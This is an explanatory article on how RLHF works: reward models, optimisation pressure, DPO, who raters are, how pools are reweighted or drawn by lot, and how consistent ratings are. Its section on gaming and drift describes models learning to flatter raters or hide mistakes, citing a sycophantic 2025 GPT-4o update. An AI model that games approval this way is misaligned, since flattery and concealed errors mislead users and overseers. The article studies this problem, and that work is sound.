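# Learning from human raters: how AI training on feedback works, drifts and is gamed

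## How AI systems learn from people's ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. It is part of post-training, the stages that follow a language model's first, very large training run on text. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule. For example, Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different AI model, and asks which is better. The question has no answer key, but readers can still choose, and RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal.

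After its first training run, a language model only continues text. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then kept going with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained further, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped. Ratings explain only part of that difference. Lambert attributes the question-and-answer format to earlier stages of training and says reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mostly affects style, meaning the tone, layout and warmth people expect from assistants.

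Raters, the people who supply the judgements, can be paid contractors, users who press a thumbs-up, or visitors to public comparison sites such as Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models.

### The loop

The loop starts with a prompt, such as Lambert's example of a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The AI model in training, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the developer samples two or more answers from it. One might briskly tell the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another might open with sympathy and suggest a single run-through.

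In a preference comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. The workers marked their choice on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not declare a tie, but the training used only which reply they preferred. The chosen answer may still be poor or contain errors, because the rater judged only that it was better than the other.

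Deployed products often collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Reactions like these from people using a released system are called user feedback.

Training generates far more answers than people could read, so developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how raters would judge an answer. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer gets a single score, so if raters liked the sympathetic opening and did not care about the advice after it, the score does not distinguish between the two.

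After testing, the developer releases the new model and users react to it. Some companies feed those reactions into the next round of training, while others use them only to compare versions.

### From choices to a score

A typical reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer taken together. The ratings contain no such numbers, only choices. Training therefore needs an assumption that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

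P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 5 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's reward.

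Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31. If the chosen answer is 1 point below, the penalty rises to 1.31 and the correction is stronger.

The Bradley-Terry formula substantially simplifies people's choices by treating them as noisy measurements of a single underlying strength for each answer. A 73% win rate could come from individual raters who waver, or from a rater pool (the set of people whose ratings a developer collects) in which 27% consistently disagree with the rest. The formula assigns the same reward gap in both cases.

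A reward model also depends on the question raters answered. Bai and colleagues collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another from "red-teaming", in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of two. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of the two largely fixed this.

### Optimisation pressure

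In practice, developers limit how far they train a policy to maximise the reward model's score, because the reward model only approximates what raters would say. Overoptimisation means maximising a learned reward to the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

The standard brake is a penalty on KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from those of the base policy, the model as it stood before optimisation against the reward. Write π for the trained policy, π₀ for the base policy, x for a prompt and y for an answer. The KL divergence is then the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from π, and it equals zero when the two policies are identical. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the training objective as

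maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the base policy. The parameter β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training shifts the policy further towards high-reward answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

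The best policy is proportional to the base policy times exp(βr), and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. To prove this, we multiply the objective by β and gather the terms under one logarithm, which gives log Z(x) minus the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the two distributions are equal.

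Suppose the base policy gives the brisk and the sympathetic reply equal probability, no other replies are possible, and the sympathetic one has a reward higher by 1. At β = 1, the trained policy gives the sympathetic reply 73% of the time, which is exactly its win rate among raters. At β = 3, it gives that reply 95% of the time, even though raters still choose the brisk one in more than a quarter of comparisons. The formula also implies that optimisation only reweights answers the base policy can already give, since an answer with zero probability under that policy keeps zero probability at any β. Real training only approximates this solution. The best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), comes close when it runs for long enough on a sufficiently flexible model.

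The technical literature defines β in two opposite ways, so readers who go on to it may need to check which one a work uses. From here on, a larger β means more pressure, as in Shapira and colleagues. Many other works use β for the inverse. Lambert, for example, multiplies the KL penalty by β, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point. A β of 0.1 in that notation equals a β of 10 in this one.

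The same amount of movement also raises reward by less as training goes on. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

A developer can also apply pressure without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the system draws N answers to a prompt from the base policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. N, rather than β, sets the amount of pressure, because drawing more answers makes it more likely that one of them is a rare, very high-scoring answer. Lambert distinguishes best-of-N from rejection sampling, in which the developer trains the model on the winning answers, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more per prompt. Other authors use the two names interchangeably.

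### Training without a separate reward model

The exponential solution links every policy to a reward. Solving it for r gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + (1/β) · log Z(x)

The last term is awkward, because computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels as soon as the reward goes into the Bradley-Terry formula:

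P(A preferred to B) = σ((1/β) · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

Everything on the right is now a probability that the two policies assign to a known answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on this expression. It increases the probability of chosen answers, relative to the base policy, by more than that of rejected ones. DPO needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no fresh answers during training, so it takes less compute and is much simpler to run. Developers have trained many widely used models with it.

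DPO is simpler, but Lambert reads the published comparisons as showing that it performs slightly worse than methods that use reinforcement learning. One suspected cause is that the training answers often come from older or different models. Another is that the objective rewards only a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Training can therefore lower both probabilities, as long as the rejected answer's falls further, and the lost probability may go to answers that no rater saw.

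DPO still requires pairs of answers. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which, according to *InstructionCP* (2024), requires only a label marking an output as desirable or undesirable for a given input. That matches the feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product, where users rarely see two answers side by side.

### One round of ratings or many

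The modern form of the method began with tasks that did not involve language. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The reward in reinforcement learning normally comes from the environment, as a game score does. Here, a person chose between two short segments of the agent's behaviour, and a reward predictor learned from those choices. The segments generally began from different situations, which made the comparisons harder to interpret, and the researchers wanted to ask people for as few comparisons as possible. The agent trained on the predicted reward while people continued to make new comparisons.

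Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to a general assistant, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its GPT-3 model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, which went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the system's own answers to prompts from a second set of 33,000, and those rankings trained the reward model. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to optimise the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT later the same year described essentially the same method.

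Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the ranking and optimisation steps can be repeated indefinitely, with new comparisons of answers from the latest model each time. They did little of this themselves, and most of their comparisons were of answers from models trained only on the written demonstrations.

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a built-in weakness of collecting ratings only once. The reward model is trained on the first policy's answers, few of which are very good. As the policy improves, it produces answers of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data, and the highest scores stop matching how people would rate the answers. Bai and colleagues saw a version of this when they split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two models gave similar scores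 up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for optimisation gave higher scores than the other.

To address this, the researchers used what they called iterated online training. Roughly every week, they retrained the reward models and policies on new ratings, then had crowdworkers rate the new policies' answers. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset, and a controlled experiment with datasets of equal size supported the finding. The new comparisons also contained more high-quality answers, which the original data had lacked. The experiment shows that repeated collection produces models that raters like better. But because crowdworkers both supplied the training ratings and judged the resulting models, the results would look much the same if some of the gain came from learning to please them.

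Repeating the process is also expensive. Lambert describes a small contract for human comparisons as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the expectation that much of the early data will be thrown away. Researchers have not settled how fresh the answers must be. The Tülu 3 paper found that some should come from the model being trained, but the training of two later models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used pairs in which both answers came from other companies' models and relied on a large difference in quality between them.

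### Human ratings beside other signals

In 2022 human ratings were almost the only source of reward for training assistants, but they are now one of several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. It lists several things the reward signals are meant to capture, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's Model Spec (a published document on intended behaviour) and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

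Automatically checked rewards have replaced ratings where a program can decide whether an answer is right, as with a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests. Shapira and colleagues observe that a checker that rewards wrong answers is badly specified and can be fixed. But a reward model that favours agreement with the user may be accurately reproducing the raters' preferences.

For questions without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge. The judge may follow general written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one prompt. Price is a strong reason to use an AI judge. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

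Even so, AI developers still use human ratings. By Lambert's account, as of November 2026, AI-generated text has largely replaced human writing as the source of example answers, but the evidence is mixed for preference comparisons. Academic studies find that AI judgements can replace human ones with little loss, particularly on chat tasks. Yet leading companies still buy human comparisons and treat them as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. People disagree and make mistakes, while an AI judge repeats the same bias in every label. Some research suggests sending difficult cases to people and the rest to AI judges.

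People also write the benchmarks and establish the correct answers that automated scoring relies on, and they supply many of the prompts. Just before release, OpenAI has a small group of users try the candidate model and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use the model.

The claim about competitive advantage is somewhat uncertain. The leading developers do not publish their mix of human and AI ratings, so the claim rests on what companies buy and what people in the industry say. Nobody has shown publicly what human ratings contribute to a current model that a good AI judge could not. The evidence does support the claim that human approval still affects both how widely used products are trained and whether they are released, which is enough for its faults to matter.

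### Gaming and drift

Training a model to earn raters' approval can go wrong in two ways. Feedback gaming is behaviour that earns approval in a way the developer did not intend, such as flattering the rater or hiding a mistake. The model need not plan this, because training makes such answers more common if they score well. Preference drift is any change over time in what raters approve of, whether it comes from fashion, experience with AI systems, a different mix of raters, or the influence of the model itself.

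OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is an example of gaming. Among several changes, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them when it should have corrected or qualified what they said. Users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. Nothing suggests that people's tastes had changed in so short a time. If users had grown fonder of flattery over a year of talking to a flattering assistant, the approval rate would have risen in the same way, but the cause would have been drift. Collecting new ratings on the newest model will track changes in people's tastes, whatever those changes are, but it will correct gaming only if raters can see what the model is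 doing.

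## Who the raters are and whom they represent

A small number of people supplied the ratings behind the first AI assistants. OpenAI found its 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It selected them partly by how well they spotted sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with its own researchers. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to stay in close contact with people doing the work full-time. They described the group as "clearly not representative" of everyone the models would serve or affect.

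*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of public documents on six families of AI models from five companies, reports that 53% of the InstructGPT contractors were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university education. By contrast, the crowdworkers in an early Anthropic study by Bai and colleagues all lived in the United States. Of these, 68% were White, and about 80% were 45 or younger. Anthropic favoured workers who produced a lot of varied, sophisticated conversation and did not check whether they agreed with its researchers.

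Headcounts can make a pool of raters look broader than it is. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions, lists 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half the data. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree because the tasks were hard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), about an earlier OpenAI project, reports a voluntary survey that 21 raters answered. They had a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

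Users who press a thumbs-up button and voters on Arena select themselves. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) criticises Arena for relying on anonymous volunteers, because nobody can check which groups are missing or correct for their absence.

Companies have disclosed less about their paid raters over time. Chalkidis found nothing further about who OpenAI's raters were in the company's documents on GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says that outside platforms recruit and manage the workers, and it lists the kinds of task they do. Google says it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but does not make clear whether those include preference comparisons. The most detailed 2026 descriptions of rater pools are for research datasets, including one from Meta, rather than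 for particular products.

### What raters are for

A representative pool of raters roughly matches the make-up of some population, while a diverse pool contains a wide range of people in whatever proportions. If a group makes up 2% of the public, a representative pool of 100 would include about two of its members. A developer who wants to know how answers might harm that group could recruit 20 of them instead, which would make the pool more diverse but less representative. Whether a pool is representative also depends on the population it is compared with, which could be the product's users, the adults of one country or everyone the product affects.

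Whether either property matters depends on why the developer is asking raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of what raters contribute, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension account, raters apply the designer's judgement to more cases than the designer has time for. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A designer who disagrees with a rating can overrule it. Coyne considers complaints about representation misplaced here, since the raters are meant to judge as the designer would.

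On the evidence account, raters give the designer information the designer lacks. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, the raters should have relevant expertise. If it is what harm an answer might do, the pool should be diverse, because people often recognise dangers to themselves that outsiders miss. If it is whether the public finds a phrase offensive, a representative sample is the natural choice, as in an opinion poll. Coyne places the work of Bai and colleagues under this account because they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

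On the authority account, the developer has a reason to follow the ratings because of who the raters are, even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares a pool of raters with this authority to a "mini-legislature" and suggests using one for political controversies, such as whether an assistant should answer a contested question or decline. Representation is essential on this account because nobody elected the raters. Their only claim to decide comes from random or representative selection, together with the developer's agreement to accept the result.

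These accounts also require different quality checks. High agreement between raters is a good sign if they are all trying to identify the same fact, but it is no test of quality if they are supposed to reflect a divided public. Coyne argues that a developer cannot coherently remove raters for disagreeing with its staff and then present the remaining ratings as the public's decision. Doing so would also make the developer look less responsible for the outcome than it is.

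The authority account is the most demanding of the three, and there is little evidence that anyone has put it into practice. Coyne's examples are research proposals. One of them, "jury learning" from 2022, lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions, so the developer keeps much of the authority.

### Does the pool change the result?

If all groups liked the same answers, the make-up of the pool would matter only on the authority account. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected data that can test whether groups differ. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. The pool included samples matched to the UK and US censuses on age, ethnicity and gender, each with a target of at least 300 people. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies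 so that workers from a few countries would not dominate.

Participants completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 AI models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to the rater's profile.

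The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of this variation is noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. The ranking also depended on the topic, with Zephyr 7B doing well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones.

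Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a sample of raters choose one model for everybody. They drew samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched US group, and samples of 100 with only men, only White people or only people aged 45 and over. They measured how well the chosen model suited the whole population and various parts of it. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average, and all-male samples did worse for the population than mixed ones. Samples of 100 White people seemed to do slightly better than representative samples for the population on average, but left non-White participants worse off.

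No model came close to suiting everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the few answers shown. The pool still leaned White, Western and educated, and it included only English speakers.

HUMAINE, the evaluation project that Petrova and colleagues describe, covers fewer countries but many more people. Its 23,404 participants came from 22 groups in the United States and the United Kingdom, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models side by side, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities. The participants made 119,890 judgements of 28 models.

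Age divided the raters most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Older participants also declared more ties (12.5%) than the youngest group (9.7%).

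These rank changes probably overstate how strongly people disagreed. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in taste could move one several places. Prolific, which employs the researchers, sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that careful sampling matters. The comparison between the three characteristics is more informative than the size of any one shift, and suggests that a pool of mostly young volunteers would give a misleading picture of what older users like.

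### When all the answers are alike

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, a religious rater has to choose between them on some other basis, such as warmth or length.

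The Bradley-Terry formula shows why more ratings would not help. Suppose an answer's reward for rater i is q + bᵢs, where q is a quality everyone recognises, s is how religious the answer is, and bᵢ is how much this rater values that. Then

P(rater i prefers A to B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + bᵢ · [s(A) − s(B)])

If both answers are equally secular, s(A) − s(B) is zero and bᵢ drops out of the formula. A believer and an atheist will then make the same choices apart from chance, and the data will look as if they agree.

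To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared people with models. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose between four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, typically one at each end of a value scale and one balanced. The fourth was the normal output of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For their analysis, the researchers used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

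People in every country were spread across both scales, although most were near the middle. The researchers then had 21 AI models answer the same prompts and used another model to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had scores in the region the models covered. That figure excludes every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, so the other 59% did not necessarily dislike what the models wrote. It does show that the models offered much less variety than people wanted when they had the choice.

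When developers sample several answers to a prompt, each draw is usually independent, so a rare type of answer stays rare. If 4% of a model's answers express traditional values, a set of four will include at least one such answer only about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). Zhang and colleagues also observed an average of 15% for traditional values, and 30% for survival values. Making the choice of words more random did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

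The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one type of answer makes another of the same type less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". Sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and sets containing a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value.

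They then tested whether this made preferences easier to learn. They built three datasets from the PRISM prompts: one with repeated samples from a single Llama model, one with the original answers from 21 models, and one with negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. An AI judge acted as a rater who consistently favours one of the four values. Training on either of the first two datasets, where answers were sampled independently, barely moved a model towards the chosen value. After training on the third, the judge preferred the fine-tuned models to their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a consistent preference becomes learnable, but not how well the method captures what real people want.

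Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, compared with £9 an hour in PRISM and HUMAINE. For the first turn of each conversation, they chose from three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. In 44% of comparisons, they also explained their choice.

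Parts of the dataset, covering 2,215 people, match each country on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers call these subsets "balanced" and reserve "representative" for the YouGov survey, which also matched people on education and region. The method is also limited by the range of values in the text the model generates, and it will miss disagreements outside that range.

### Reweighting a pool

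A developer with an unbalanced pool of raters can correct the proportions afterwards with post-stratification, which gives each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If a group is 50% of the public but 20% of the pool, each member gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and everyone else gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

Suppose 70% of the under-represented group and 40% of the others prefer answer A to answer B. In the raw pool, A has 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46% support and loses. After weighting, it has 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% and wins.

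The correction makes the result less precise. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a pool of 1,000 people, this is 1,000² / (200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 640. The weighted pool is about as informative as 640 people sampled in the right proportions.

HUMAINE does something similar inside a statistical model. Petrova and colleagues estimate an average skill θ for each AI model and an adjustment u for how much each group likes it more or less than average. The population score is then

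θ_pop = θ + (1/√3) · (Σ w·u over age groups + Σ w·u over ethnic groups + Σ w·u over political groups)

where w is each group's share of the population. The factor 1/√3 keeps three sets of adjustments on the same scale as one.

### Choosing raters by lot

Another approach is to choose a smaller panel that already has the right proportions. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrowed the method from citizens' assemblies, which select members by lottery (sortition).

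The panel was drawn from the 1,394 PRISM participants who had given usable ratings, with quotas set to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its target, so a category with a target of 50% could make up between 45% and 55%. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. Many panels of that size were possible, and the LEXIMIN algorithm assigned each a probability of being drawn. It sets these probabilities so that the lowest chance any participant has of being selected is as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. People with the same characteristics have the same chance.

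The researchers used this lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its 5,737 comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they kept all 57,750 comparisons and weighted each rater by πᵢ, the probability that the lottery would select them. If Lᵢ is the average training penalty on rater i's comparisons and k is the panel size, the two objectives are

Hard Panel: (1/k) · Σ Lᵢ over the panel's members

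Soft Panel: (1/k) · Σ πᵢLᵢ over all raters

Rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ, so averaging the Hard Panel objective over every panel the lottery could draw gives the Soft Panel objective. Using Lᵢ also gives raters no extra influence for submitting more ratings.

Sana and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the Hard Panel, the Soft Panel, the full pool without weights, and the 230 people in PRISM's own US census-matched sample. They tested the resulting models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to every question five times.

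The Hard Panel model ranked first, followed by the models for PRISM's US sample, the Soft Panel and the full pool, and then the untrained model. The Hard Panel model's answers beat the full-pool model's 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model's did so 52.0% of the time. Smaller Llama models ranked in the same order, with narrower gaps.

These results are encouraging for representative panels, but the gap between the Hard and Soft Panels is hard to explain, because both are designed for the same demographic balance and their objectives are equal on average. If balance explained the Hard Panel's success, the Soft Panel should have had most of the same success. The Hard Panel's lead may instead come from the luck of drawing one particular panel, or from training on a small set of comparisons about 20 times, while the full pool's model was trained on its data twice. When the researchers retrained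 the Hard Panel model for fewer steps, the ranking did not change, but this only reduced the repetition. The main comparison does not include a model trained on 145 people chosen without quotas, which would help to separate these explanations.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were in the UK. A retired woman in Britain could count toward the quotas for American women and American retirees. Because an AI model did all the judging, the study does not show that Americans would prefer the result.

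### What weights and quotas cannot repair

Reweighting cannot represent a group with no raters in the pool, because calculating the group's weight would mean dividing by its share of the pool, which is zero. It therefore cannot add the views of people who do not speak English to PRISM, or those of people in countries other than the United States and the UK to HUMAINE.

When a pool includes only a few members of a group, estimates for that group are unreliable. If a group is 10% of the public but only five people in a pool of 1,000, each of the five gets a weight of 20, so one unusual person can change the result. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) asked 550 people what someone should do in everyday dilemmas. Raters whose gender was listed as "other" chose the action showing emotion regulation 33% of the time, compared with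 47% for women and 48% for men. But the 33% is based on 18 ratings, so chance alone could easily move it by 20 percentage points. HUMAINE's statistical model steadies such estimates by pulling them towards the average, which can also hide a real difference.

A panel that matches the population on each characteristic separately can still miss combinations of them. It could be half women and have the right number of people over 55 without including a single older woman. The sortition study set its quotas this way because its population figures covered each characteristic separately, and HUMAINE simply adds the separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics.

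The most basic problem with weighting is that people in the same group disagree, so a group's members in the pool may not resemble those outside it. For example, older people who sign up for online studies may be unusually comfortable with technology. Giving them more weight would amplify their views without making them more typical of older people.

Taubenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that these differences between individuals can be far larger than differences between groups. Ten people judged each of 2,262 dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team. Raters were closely divided on many of them, but the group averages were almost identical. Raters in England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. The largest age difference was also on empathy, with 47% for people aged 18 to 34 and 41% for those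 aged 45 to 54. A rough calculation from the published averages implies that age accounts for about 0.2% of the variance in those choices.

That figure measures only a general tendency to choose the empathetic action, so it may understate the role of age. Two age groups could each choose that action in half the dilemmas and have the same average, even if they disagreed on every dilemma. The raters also came mainly from the United States and the UK, which limits what the study can show about culture.

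HUMAINE's age differences do not contradict these findings. Its participants compared whole conversations, where tone and presentation matter, while Taubenfeld's raters chose between two courses of action. In PRISM, identity also had a patchy influence on what people wanted to discuss. Kirk and colleagues found that about 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

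Demographic balance is therefore worth having, especially when a developer claims to speak for the public, but much of the disagreement between raters will remain. Measuring that disagreement directly requires several people to rate the same answers. In PRISM and in Anthropic's public dataset, only one person rated the answers to each prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with ratings from at least ten people each.

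## What a rating records

A developer can see whether people disagree by having several of them rate the same answer, and can check whether one person has a settled preference by having that person rate it more than once. One PRISM participant scored an identical exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The user's message was "Hello" and the model's answer was "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

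Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found this case in PRISM's public data (*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). They argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before working out how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to place ratings on a spectrum from no preference to a stable preference.

### From no opinion to a stable preference

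Non-attitudes are answers that people give when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same survey question months apart. People may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues class the "Hello" scores as non-attitudes because they cannot think of a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side, so the 10 might only mean that this greeting was the dullest of the answers shown.

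Constructed preferences are judgements that people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A treatment with a "90% survival rate" also has a "10% mortality rate", but people choose differently depending on which wording they see. In PRISM, a rater gave the same neutral answer to whether Kanye West was a good role model a score of 87 once and 54 another time. The rater may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Ratings like these still contain some information. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can reasonably learn.

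A preference is stable if the person would choose the same way on another day or if the question were worded differently. People are most likely to have stable preferences when one answer is plainly worse. In a study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers were shown some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and they scored these below the proper answer more than 97% of the time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI answers, and the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967, which is higher than random scoring could produce.

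Many comparisons are harder than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time where they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". If each rater has a fixed favourite in each comparison and independently reports the wrong one with probability e each time, then, leaving ties aside, the two choices match with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 68% gives e = 0.2, or one wrong choice in five, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

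### Testing raters for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar contradictions in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026). In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent, and in PRISM, 20% of 683 were.

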